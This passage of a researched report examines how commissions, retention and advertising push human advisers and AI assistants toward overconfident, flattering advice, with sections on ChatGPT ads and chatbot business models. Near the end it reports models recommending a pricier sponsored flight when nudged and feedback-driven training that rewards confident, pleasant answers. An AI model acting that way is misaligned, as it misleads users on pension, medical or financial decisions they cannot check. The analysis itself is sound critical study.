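Honest mistakes probably explain part of the Indian results too. The official study guide for Indian insurance agents falsely stated that nothing else could replicate whole life insurance. In the published 2017 version, Anagol and colleagues add a survey of agents and attribute the poor advice to both commissions and limited product knowledge.

This evidence doesn't rule out harm from commissions. Linnainmaa and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest may still drive some advisers, and that other firms and countries may differ. They also raise the possibility that a firm with bad incentives could profit from the conflict by choosing advisers who sincerely believe in the expensive advice they give.

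They don't think this happened at the two Canadian firms, where advisers worked more like franchisees and the firms did little screening beyond checking licenses, so the selecting was left to clients. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of still being in business a year later, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer. If clients like advisers who are enthusiastic about last year's winners, advisers who sincerely feel that way will prosper while skeptics leave for other work, without anyone having to lie. I think this is the most worrying possibility for Jain's argument about retention, because removing dishonest people wouldn't stop it.

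### Why telling clients about the conflict can fail

Making advisers disclose how they earn their money, so that clients can discount what they hear, can make the advice worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely, and some of the advisers earned more when the guess was high. According to Anagol and colleagues' summary, disclosure created more trust, and advisers took advantage of it to give worse advice.

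Disclosing a conflict of interest could leave a client worse off. Suppose the coins are worth $20. An adviser with a hidden conflict suggests $23, and the client believes it. An adviser who has disclosed the conflict expects the client to discount the advice, perhaps feels that the client has been fairly warned, and suggests $29. The client takes off only $3, because the adviser has been frank, and guesses $26. To correct the estimate properly, the client would need to know how much the adviser had exaggerated, and the disclosure doesn't reveal that.

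Advising on a jar of coins is very different from advising on a pension, and the advisers in the experiment had no repeat business to lose. But disclosure has also had disappointing results outside that laboratory. Anagol and colleagues cite an insurance experiment by de Meza and colleagues in which the stakes were large and disclosure did not change what buyers did. Germany required advisers to explain their pay at the start of a session, but Schoar told a congressional forum that the rule had no noticeable effect because it is too easy to overwhelm a client with information.

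In India, a disclosure rule failed to improve the advice insurance agents gave. From July 1, 2010, agents had to disclose their commission on one product, a savings policy that invests in shares. They already had to disclose the total charges, so the new rule told customers only how much of the money went to the agent. When shoppers asked about that policy, agents recommended it in 80% to 90% of visits before the rule took effect and in 40% to 65% afterwards. The drop was 19 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the agents visited before and after. The agents evidently expected disclosure to hurt sales. But they switched to ordinary whole life policies, whose commissions were also high and still secret, and recommended term insurance no more often than before.

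A rule covering every product would have closed that loophole, though it might not have led customers to buy term insurance. Many customers already seem to know about the conflict. In a survey by the brokerage Upstox, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Majority of life insurance customers say agents prioritize commissions over their needs*, 63% of Indian life insurance buyers believed their agent had put commission first, and they had bought a policy anyway.

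Clients may find it easier to act on information about a product's price than about an adviser's motives. Anagol and colleagues also cite Bertrand and Morse (2011), who found that people took out fewer payday loans after seeing how the fees add up over time. A borrower can use that figure without deciding how far to trust the lender.

### A sale or a client's continued approval

A commission pays an adviser for a particular sale, while revenue from retention depends on the client's continued approval, regardless of what, if anything, the client buys. The two therefore put different clients at risk.

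To earn much from the shopper who already held index funds, an adviser on commission had to find fault with the portfolio. An adviser paid by renewals could simply tell that shopper to carry on, which would be correct and welcome advice. Disagreeing with the return-chaser might lose the client under either arrangement, but the adviser paid by renewals has no product to sell that might make the argument worthwhile. So retention revenue should do the least harm to people who arrive with sound beliefs and the most to people who want to hear that a bad plan is a good one.

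The Boston advisers may have felt both pressures. Their first reaction to the index portfolio was positive more often than their first reaction to the return-chaser's portfolio, by 20 percentage points, but they then advised the client to change the index portfolio.

Real pay schemes also mix the two. The Canadian advisers received "trailing" commissions for as long as a client kept a fund, so they had a reason to keep clients content. Indian insurance commissions were close to a pure payment for the sale. On the 15,140-rupee policy, the bank's ceilings would allow a commission of about 5,300 rupees in the first year and 1,100 in the second. A customer who let a policy lapse within three years typically got nothing back, but by then the agent had collected most of the commission. An agent whose pay depended on renewals would have lost income when that customer left.

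Commissions push every client toward the same few products, a pattern that outsiders can look for. Revenue from keeping users isn't tied to particular products, so a mystery shopper testing for its effects would have to record how certain the adviser sounded and express a mistaken belief to see whether the adviser would contradict it.

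## Does sounding certain keep customers?

Real advisers who sound certain may also know more, so it is hard to tell whether certainty itself wins clients. Psychologists therefore study invented advisers, whose confidence and accuracy they can set separately.

In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*) showed college students two fictional financial advisers who each estimated how likely various stocks were to go up. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Each time, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to an earlier Wake Forest University press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

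Two advisers can make the same number of correct calls even though one's percentages deserve much more trust than the other's. Suppose each gets 18 of the 24 stocks right, but one says "75% sure" every time and the other says "95% sure." The first has a Brier score of 0.1875 and the second 0.2275, where lower is better. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap between the second adviser's stated 95% and actual 75%. A client who bets heavily because of that 95% will be betting on a wrong call about one time in four.

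In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made. Price and Stone call this a *confidence heuristic*, a rule of thumb by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. But the students' preference about whom to hire doesn't show whether they would go back to that adviser, which is what retention measures.

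### Advisers who compete for buyers

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, had participants sell advice to each other. In one experiment the advisers competed for customers, and in another each adviser had a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they competed. A third experiment gave the same result with advisers who differed in quality.

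A New Scientist article, which the blog Crossing Wall Street reposted in 2009 as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not the adviser's guess. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. The trend toward greater precision disappeared when buyers had only one adviser and just decided whether to buy.

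Because buyers could return to an adviser or switch, this comes closer to a test of retention than a single hiring decision does. In the later rounds they tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than made up for it. So a bad record did cost advisers some business, just less than sounding sure brought in. (Eight rounds of guessing weights is a short relationship, and nobody's pension depended on it.)

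Client rewards don't fully explain why advisers exaggerate. *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) compared advisers with people who made the same kind of judgments privately. The advisers expressed more overconfidence, and continued to do so after clients punished them for it. They weren't deceiving themselves, because they stated more confidence than they privately had. They did this when they expected others to assess their competence and stood to gain from looking competent. Some human overconfidence may therefore be a habit of self-promotion that loses the adviser business.

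### An unsure adviser or an uncertain answer

An adviser can sound certain by seeming self-assured or by giving advice that expresses no doubt. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, a set of 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how people rated advisers who predicted sports results. Some advisers predicted flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win a baseball game, while others began with "I am not sure, but I think." Participants rated the unsure advisers lower, as earlier research would suggest. But when an adviser put the Cubs' chances at 57%, called them more likely to win, or predicted a basketball score as a range from 197 to 217 points,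 participants rated the advice at least as highly as a flat prediction. When they had to choose between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included the uncertainty. They did, however, dislike the word "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

An adviser who tells a client "I'm not sure, but I'd wait until 70" would presumably lose some standing. These results suggest that the adviser would lose little or none by saying "Waiting pays off if you live past about 80, so let's talk about your health," which is at least as honest about the uncertainty.

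This seems to conflict with Price and Stone, whose students preferred the more extreme percentages. The reason may be that sports fans know nobody can be sure who will win, so a flat prediction looks naive to them. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* supports this explanation. In its experiments, reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones, except when cues suggested that the situation really was close to certain. Advisers could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. Well-calibrated advisers do vary their confidence, sounding sure about easy questions and doubtful about hard ones.

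The comparison is less reassuring for advice about pensions or tax. Someone who thinks an expert could simply look up the correct age to claim Social Security may take a probability as a sign of ignorance. If so, advisers who sound certain will appeal most to the people who least understand how uncertain their question is.

### What changes when clients can check

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied whether clients could find out how accurate an adviser was. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice, and could then revise their guesses. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average that the weight fell in a particular ten-pound band, and hesitant ones were 30% sure. In each group, half of the advisers were right about five photographs in a row, and the other half were wrong by at least two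 bands every time.

In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each photograph. On a five-point credibility scale, they rated inaccurate advisers at 2.23 when they were confident and 2.84 when they were hesitant. Accurate advisers scored slightly higher when confident, at 4.00 compared with 3.67. The adviser's accuracy affected how far participants moved their guesses toward the advice, but confidence had no detectable effect.

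In the second study, some of the 377 participants got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some got none, and the rest could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph by guessing well.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Movement toward a confident adviser | Movement toward a hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% (difference could be chance) |
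| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

Without feedback, advisers who were always wrong were as persuasive as those who were always right. Participants kept some doubts, but these did not show in their guesses. Without feedback, they gave confident advisers a credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 they gave confident advisers they knew to be accurate.

The most troubling result is that participants were less likely to check a confident adviser. When the adviser was hesitant, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% when the adviser was confident. On average, participants bought feedback 1.58 times out of a possible five with a hesitant adviser and 0.63 times with a confident one. Confidence therefore persuaded people and also made them less likely to discover that it was unjustified. Similarly, in Jain's account, Suzy gets a fluent answer and never calls a planner.

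The experiment probably makes checking look more effective than it usually is. An adviser who is wrong five times out of five is easy to catch once the results are visible, but few real advisers are so consistently wrong.

### Clients who rate good and bad advice alike

The less-informed participants in Schoar's video experiment rated the case for index funds about the same as the case for active funds, so such clients may not be able to protect themselves by recognizing bad advice before they know how it turns out. Schoar and Yang Sun report the full results for 521 people in the Boston area who took part in 2012. They divided participants into two roughly equal groups by their answers to eight questions about finance.

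Schoar and Sun scored participants' beliefs from -4 (strongly in favor of active investing) to +4 (strongly in favor of index funds). Among better-informed participants whose beliefs the video contradicted, the case for index funds shifted beliefs by 2.8 points and the case for active funds by only 0.85. Among less-informed participants, the corresponding shifts were 3.3 and 2.3 points.

The participants were much better educated than the US population, so the average client may be even easier to sway in either direction.

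Participants also said whether they would return to the adviser with their own money. Better-informed participants were less willing to return to an adviser who had recommended active funds. People who already favored index funds and heard the case for them rated the advice more highly than people who favored active investing and heard the case for that, but they were no more willing to return. Schoar and Sun infer that recommending index funds is unlikely to be profitable for advisers. This suggests that clients can approve of an honest adviser without giving them much repeat business.

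More encouragingly, clients who couldn't judge the advice could still take account of how the adviser was paid. In Schoar and Sun's videos, some advisers said they earned a flat fee and others said they earned commissions. Participants rated the flat-fee advisers' recommendations about half a point higher on a nine-point scale and moved their beliefs further toward that advice. The effects were stronger among less-informed participants. But the advisers were actors following fixed scripts, so they couldn't exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, as advisers did in the coin-jar experiment.

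Schoar and Sun varied the recommendation but not how certain the actors sounded. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how well clients notice bad advice, which strongly affects whether hype is profitable.

### How much exaggeration would pay

A small model, made for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how clients' preference for certainty and their ability to notice errors might combine.

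An adviser is right with probability *p* and states confidence *c*. The adviser gains *b* for each unit of stated confidence, through clients who sign up or stay. If the client notices that the confidence is misstated, which happens with probability *d*, the adviser loses *k* times the excess Brier score.

The excess is the part of the Brier score that honesty would have avoided. An adviser who is right with probability *p* and states *c* can expect a score of

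p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

Even an honest adviser has to accept the first term on the right, because the world is uncertain. The second term is the excess, and it is zero when stated confidence equals the true rate of being right. The adviser's expected payoff is then

bc − dk(c − p)²

Raising *c* slightly earns *b* per unit and costs 2*dk*(*c* − *p*) per unit. Exaggerating further pays until the two are equal, which gives

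c = p + b/(2dk)

Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the adviser states 100% whenever the formula gives more. Suppose the adviser is right 60% of the time, with *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 1.

| Chance that the client notices (*d*) | Most profitable stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 10 points |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 20 points |
| 0.125 or less | 1.00 | 40 points |

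In the second row, an adviser that says 70% instead of 60% gains an extra 0.010 and loses an expected 0.005. If it said 80%, it would gain 0.020 and lose 0.020, so it would do no better than by being honest. At *d* = 0.125, an adviser that claims complete certainty gains 0.040 and loses only 0.020.

Halving the chance of detection doubles the exaggeration, up to the cap. But even a client who notices every misstatement gets some exaggeration, because the penalty for a small one is tiny. This all assumes that clients prefer confident advice, so that *b* is positive. If they are indifferent to stated confidence, the adviser profits most by being honest. If they prefer advice that admits uncertainty, as Gaertig and Simmons's participants often did, the adviser gains by understating its confidence.

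Credence goods are the dangerous case because *d* is low for several reasons. The result may arrive after the client has stopped paying, as with a pension decision that takes more than ten years to break even. Even then, the client sees only what happened, not what would have happened under the alternative. And a single bad result is weak evidence about the adviser's calibration.

If an adviser claims to be 90% sure of each answer but is right only 60% of the time, a client who can check ten answers will usually find out. The adviser will get about six right, and someone who was right 90% of the time would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The same adviser would be much less likely to be caught claiming 70%, because someone who was right 70% of the time would get six or fewer right about 35% of the time. But few people claim a pension or settle a divorce even twice, so clients rarely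 have ten answers to check on such decisions.

In the model, the chance of detection, *d*, is fixed, but Sah and colleagues found that people check confident advisers less. Suppose *d* falls steadily from 0.5 when the adviser states 60% to 0.25 at 100%. The adviser then profits most by stating about 73%, up from 70%.

The model also has more important omissions. It leaves out sycophancy, because the adviser chooses only how sure to sound, not what to recommend. It also leaves out conscience and the law, and it assumes that each client detects errors alone. A human adviser's mistakes are scattered among clients who never meet, but one AI model may give similar answers to millions of people, so a journalist or researcher who tests the AI can find a fault that no single user would notice. That could make *d* higher for an AI company than for a financial planner, at least for faults that become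 well known.

### Whether rivals and reputation correct the fault

Economists have studied a similar problem in news, which readers often can't check. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) begins its survey of the theory with a model in which outlets care only about profit and earn advertising money for each reader. Readers want to choose correctly between two actions, have no leaning toward either, and know how each outlet reports. Reading takes time, so they read only if the news improves their choice enough.

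Suppose an outlet's information is right 80% of the time, so readers who follow its honest reports choose correctly 80% of the time. If the outlet reverses half of the findings that point in one direction, its readers choose correctly only 65% of the time. Fewer people then find it worth reading, and it loses advertising money. Reporting without bias is therefore the most profitable policy, even for a monopoly. This qualifies Jain's argument, because it shows that the need for an audience does not produce distortion by itself. But these readers know each outlet's reporting policy before they choose, while buyers of a credence good know little about the seller's policy.

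A news outlet can be biased because its owner wants readers to act in a certain way. Competition reduces this kind of bias because readers choose the less biased outlet, so each rival gains by being slightly more honest than the other. In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, competition removes the bias completely, even when both owners want to push readers in the same direction.

Customers' existing beliefs can also bias advice, and an adviser's concern for reputation may make this worse. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) considers customers who don't know how good a source is and judge it partly by whether its reports match what they already believe. This can be rational. Suppose Suzy is 80% sure that she should claim her pension now, and thinks her adviser is equally likely to be an expert who is always right or a fraud who tosses a coin. If the adviser agrees with her,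 the chance that the adviser is an expert rises from 50% to about 62%. If the adviser disagrees, it falls to about 29%. An adviser who wants to look competent therefore has a reason to agree with her, even when the adviser has evidence that she is wrong.

Schoar and Sun's participants behaved roughly like this. They rated advice 0.64 points lower, on a nine-point scale, when it contradicted their earlier beliefs.

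Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when customers receive independent evidence, much as a higher *d* reduces exaggeration in the model above. They also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, because one outlet's report can show that another's was false.

Mullainathan and Shleifer reach a gloomier conclusion in *The Market for News* (2005) because they assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. When readers share a belief, competing newspapers all slant toward it, and competition only lowers the price. When readers disagree, newspapers divide up the audience and slant toward the extremes. A conscientious reader could get a balanced picture by reading several papers, but most people don't much want to pay for news that contradicts their beliefs.

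Competition increased overconfidence in Radzevick and Moore's experiments but removes bias in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, probably because what buyers can compare differs. Buyers in the weight-guessing game saw each adviser's confidence before they paid but learned about accuracy slowly, so advisers competed on confidence. Outlets in the model compete on honesty because readers know how honestly each one reports. The credit-rating comparison also fits this explanation, because professional bond investors had good reason to compare an agency's ratings with later defaults.

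Competition between AI assistants could either discourage overconfidence or reward it. Users can put the same question to two assistants in a minute or so, which is much easier than visiting two financial planners, and if the answers conflict, they can tell that at least one is overconfident. But assistants trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, and a user who compares two answers without checking either may choose the more confident one.

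### When a machine admits uncertainty

People might react differently to doubt from a machine, perhaps because they expect a computer to know the answer. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) provides some evidence from 12 studies with 17,615 participants. The advice came from a statistical model in ten of the studies and from a human in the other two.

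In most of the studies, participants predicted a result, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw the adviser's prediction. They chose which of the two to submit, knowing they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Some saw only a best guess of 45 points. Others saw the same guess and were told there was a 75% chance the total would be between 30 and 60. In one study, participants predicted US deaths from COVID-19 and could adjust their number after seeing a model's forecast.

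In 11 of the 12 studies, participants relied more on the advice when it came with a range, though in some of them the difference could have been due to chance. This held for good and poor advice, and whether or not participants knew the adviser's past record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range may make the adviser more credible, and that it also lets people check their own guesses. Someone who predicted 75 points can see that this is unlikely by the model's estimate, and may defer to the model.

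This bears on Jain's argument because it is fairly good evidence that an automated adviser can be persuasive without hiding uncertainty. The ranges were based on past results, betting odds or similar data, so they were honest as well as popular. But a model that forecasts football scores is very different from a chatbot that discusses someone's retirement, and participants had no subscription to renew. They also knew that the final score was uncertain, whereas users may not realize that the answer to a medical or legal question is uncertain too.

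The form of the hedge could matter a lot for chatbots. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure, but" resembles the human advisers whom participants marked down in the 2018 studies, while one that gives a range resembles the statistical model. A company that saw users turn away from "I'm not sure" could replace the phrase with a well-founded range. It could also delete the phrase and leave the answer unhedged, which takes less work and may please users just as much.

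## How do AI companies earn money from users who come back?

Whether an AI company would gain by leaving "I'm not sure" out of its AI's answers depends partly on how the company earns money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses most of the available methods. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, advertising, and APIs, which let other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software and pay for what they use.

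In August 2026, OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year, roughly double its rate at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Ads in ChatGPT reached a rate of $1 billion a year that month, less than 2.5% of the total. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These figures project a short recent period over a whole year, so a rate measured just after a shopping spike may not last.

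Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells subscriptions and business access but no ads. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) write in *Monetizing Intelligence* that Microsoft has ad formats built for its Copilot assistant, and that Meta uses what people tell its AI features to personalize ads across its apps.

| Source of revenue | What an extra message does for the company | What the company most needs |
|---|---|---|
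| Flat subscription | Costs computing power and earns nothing directly | The user renews |
| Payment per use | Earns money if the price exceeds the computing cost | The customer uses more |
| Fixed business contract | Costs computing power and earns nothing directly | The employer renews |
| Advertising | Earns money if the ads bring in more than the computing cost | The user comes back often, ideally with something to buy |

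### What an extra message is worth

Under a flat fee, every extra message reduces the company's profit. In an invented example, a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 500 messages that cost the company one cent each, so the company keeps $15. If the subscriber sends another 100 messages, the company keeps $14.

The extra messages could still be profitable if they make the subscriber more likely to renew. If someone who renews stays for 20 months on average, a renewal is worth about $300, so spending $1 on extra messages is worthwhile if it raises the chance of renewal by a third of a percentage point. A company that charges flat fees can therefore have a good reason to encourage heavy use, but only as a means to renewal, because it earns the most from subscribers who rarely send messages and never cancel.

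Computing costs are large enough to matter. OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. The computing figure presumably includes training new models as well as answering users.

A company that charges per use has a direct reason to want more use and longer answers, but many of its customers can check what they get. A software firm that pays for AI-written code can run the code, and it will probably switch suppliers if the code keeps failing. Such firms resemble the professional bond investors who once paid for cautious credit ratings. Checking offers weaker protection when a firm uses the same model to build a tax chatbot for the public, because the people who read the advice didn't choose the supplier.

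Advertising should reward time and repeat visits most directly, since each visit is another chance to show an ad. For now, though, ChatGPT's ads don't cover the cost of the conversations around them. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a working paper in which Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze estimate that ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while answering that user's questions costs about $5. On those averages, a free user who doubled their use would cost OpenAI another $5 and bring in another $1. If the $1 estimate reflects August's revenue, the rate after Cyber Monday would raise it to about $3, still less than the $5 cost.

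OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 in revenue per free user. If computing costs stayed at $5 per user, doubling someone's use would bring in another $40 and cost another $5. So the direct incentive to keep free users talking is weak today but would become strong if the ad business grew as planned. OpenAI may also accept losses now to build a habit that earns money later, in which case it already has an incentive to keep them talking.

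### How ads came to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). The ads began in the United States on February 9 for adults on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads debut as agencies test influence over clicks* reports that the more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the plans for businesses and schools stayed free of ads. OpenAI has said it will always offer a plan without ads, but it hasn't ruled out ads on other paid tiers.

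ChatGPT's ads appear in labeled boxes below the answer. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for recipe ideas and sees an ad for a grocery delivery service. At launch, free users could refuse ads if they accepted fewer messages a day. That offer makes sense only if somebody has to cover the cost of messages.

OpenAI (2026) promised that answers would remain "independent and unbiased", that conversations would stay private, and that people would keep control over their experience. But its ad system uses the conversations. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. This doesn't by itself break the privacy promise, because OpenAI can use a conversation to choose an ad without showing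 the conversation to the advertiser.

AdExchanger reported that the first advertisers on ChatGPT paid $60 per thousand views. On April 21, OpenAI began selling ads by the click. Battelle (2026) argues in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* that selling by the click will change ChatGPT, because advertisers can now compare their results with those from Google or Meta, and OpenAI will have to modify its products if it falls behind.

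Kaiser and Schulze's figures suggest that ChatGPT ads are worth less to advertisers than Google search ads. In sales data from US traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. They calculate that a ChatGPT click is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who expects the same return as from paid search. The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 per click. At that price, OpenAI needs a click on about one ad in 29 to match the original six cents a view, but at $0.26 it would need a click on almost one in four.

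One obvious remedy is to put the ads inside the answers, which Rijo notes could make people trust ChatGPT less. There are already some signs of a cost. Kaiser and Schulze compared countries where ads had started with the European Union, which had none until August 24, and estimated that ads came with a 6% to 8% drop in the unpaid visits ChatGPT sends to shops. (Some users may simply have clicked an ad instead of an ordinary link, so this doesn't show that they left.)

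Payment by the click resembles a commission more than a subscription. With payment by the view, a long, aimless chat earns money as long as ads appear in it. With payment by the click, OpenAI earns money only when the user responds to an advertiser, so a conversation about what to buy is worth much more than one about ideas. Suzy, the retiree in Jain's example, would then risk being nudged toward a product as well as being kept happy. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI began to allow some health and finance ads in August. The company had changed its ad rules four times since March, so users can't count on any particular rule lasting long.

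### What the promise of independent answers leaves out

Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's promise. Researchers who collected thousands of ChatGPT ads found them clearly separate from the text of the answers. But *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot tell whether training has tilted an answer toward some product. Models can favor a product when instructed to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently told to, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price.

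OpenAI's promise, even if kept, covers only the influence of advertisers. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use "shadow principals" for the parties besides the user whose aims an AI system may serve, including developers as well as advertisers. An answer free of advertisers' influence could still be overconfident because confident answers bring people back.

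Ads could also make advice worse even if the model's training stayed the same. In a survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants that Ji and colleagues cite, 27% said they would be less willing to use personalization once ads arrived. Someone who doesn't want ads about illness might leave out a spouse's poor health, which is the detail needed for Suzy's answer.

### Who sees the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, who collected the ads, published their study in August. They set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and races, then recorded 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers over more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is about one ad for every 35 conversations. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), written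 for the US think tank Brookings in October, returns to the question of who sees ads.

Accounts that represented poorer people saw more ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so an account with an income $50,000 lower had nearly three times the odds. The researchers found no statistically significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

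The researchers couldn't tell why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted certain audiences, or the simulated users may have had different conversations. The result does not show that OpenAI targets people with less money. But it is concerning given Gallup's finding that financially stressed Americans who seek guidance turn to AI more often than to a professional adviser. If ads come to distort advice, the people who see the most ads may be the least able to get a second opinion.

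Without ads, though, many of these people might have no useful assistant. Ji and colleagues use a mathematical model of a monopoly that sets the quality, price and number of ads for each of its plans. Better answers cost more to produce but also make the ads more valuable. With subscriptions alone, the company offers nothing useful to the people who would pay least, because a decent cheap plan would tempt higher-paying customers to switch to it. Ad revenue can make it profitable to serve the people who would pay least.

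In the same model, people on the middle plans get worse service than they would without ads. This makes the ad-free plan more attractive by comparison, so the company can charge more for it without improving it. In some cases, a limit on ads is better for users as a whole than either a ban or no limit. However, the model assumes that people know how much useful help each plan gives them. With pension advice they don't, so the model may understate the harm from ads that make answers worse in ways nobody notices.

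### Companies that keep ads out

Anthropic explained why it refuses ads in a February 2026 post, *Claude is a space to think*. It argued that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often, even though the most useful conversation may be short.

This is a good argument against ads, but some of it applies to Anthropic's own subscriptions. A subscriber who stops returning will probably cancel. Refusing ads removes the advertisers' influence and the payment for each visit, but Anthropic still needs renewals. The refusal is also good marketing. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic mocked OpenAI's decision to run ads in Super Bowl commercials. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* quotes Anthropic's slogan, "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

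Google's position is much less firm. Search Engine Land reported that Gemini still had no sponsored buttons in its answers in spring 2026, but that Google was not ruling them out. Google already sells ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Ji and colleagues note that it uses both the user's query and the text of the summary to choose those ads.

### Does coming back show that the assistant helped?

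OpenAI has argued that its interests match its users'. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published six months before the first ads, the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI's reasoning was that people will subscribe "for the long haul" if ChatGPT really helps them.

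OpenAI's case is about right for tasks whose results users can check immediately, such as writing a spreadsheet formula. The flat fee also supports it, since a subscriber who gets a quick answer and leaves costs less to serve than one who stays longer.

The argument fails for credence goods. The mystery shoppers in Boston would have gone back to many advisers who recommended expensive funds, and nothing suggests that chatbot users are better at judging advice. A long subscription helps only if the user discovers the mistake while still subscribed. The renewing subscriber in the invented example above, who stays for 20 months, would leave years before learning whether a pension choice had paid off.

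Whether people return also depends on everything they use the assistant for. Suzy might ask 300 questions a year about recipes, emails and travel, and one about her pension. Her decision to renew will depend almost entirely on the 300. So a high return rate is almost no evidence of how good the pension answer was, but OpenAI would also gain almost nothing by exaggerating there. The greater danger is probably that a confident manner, which pleases people on everyday questions, carries over to the rare question where it does harm.

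Marchal and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that the industry is moving toward business models "predicated on user retention", and that developers may harm users' long-term interests by treating short-term metrics as a stand-in for usefulness. Their only source for the trend is a newspaper article about a device OpenAI is developing, but subscriptions and ads both depend on people returning. They call the problem unsolved. One remedy they suggest is a market in which people choose between assistants with different approaches, including some that challenge their users. They add that this would need independent tests and clear labels. Without those, people would be choosing assistants by how they sound, because it is hard to judge the quality of advice even after using it.

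LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues in *Are you the customer, or the product?* that paying for an assistant doesn't put it on the user's side. Subscribers can still be the product, it says, because companies feed their reactions back into training. A thumbs-up or a return the next day costs almost nothing to record, while checking whether an answer was true is slow and expensive. Reactions therefore shape training more than accuracy does, which favors confident, pleasant answers.

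LawZero's example is a man who wants to quit his job to trade stocks after three profitable months. One reply asks about his gut feelings and offers a daily check-in. Another tells him he has a rare edge and should go for it. A third explains that three months can't distinguish skill from luck, and asks about his losses in bad markets, his returns after tax and his savings. He can't easily tell which reply is best, since three good months feel like proof, so his reaction is a poor guide to its quality. Here LawZero's argument is much more convincing than OpenAI's. (The third reply also ends by inviting him to continue, so a follow-up question isn't enough to show that a company is fishing for engagement.)

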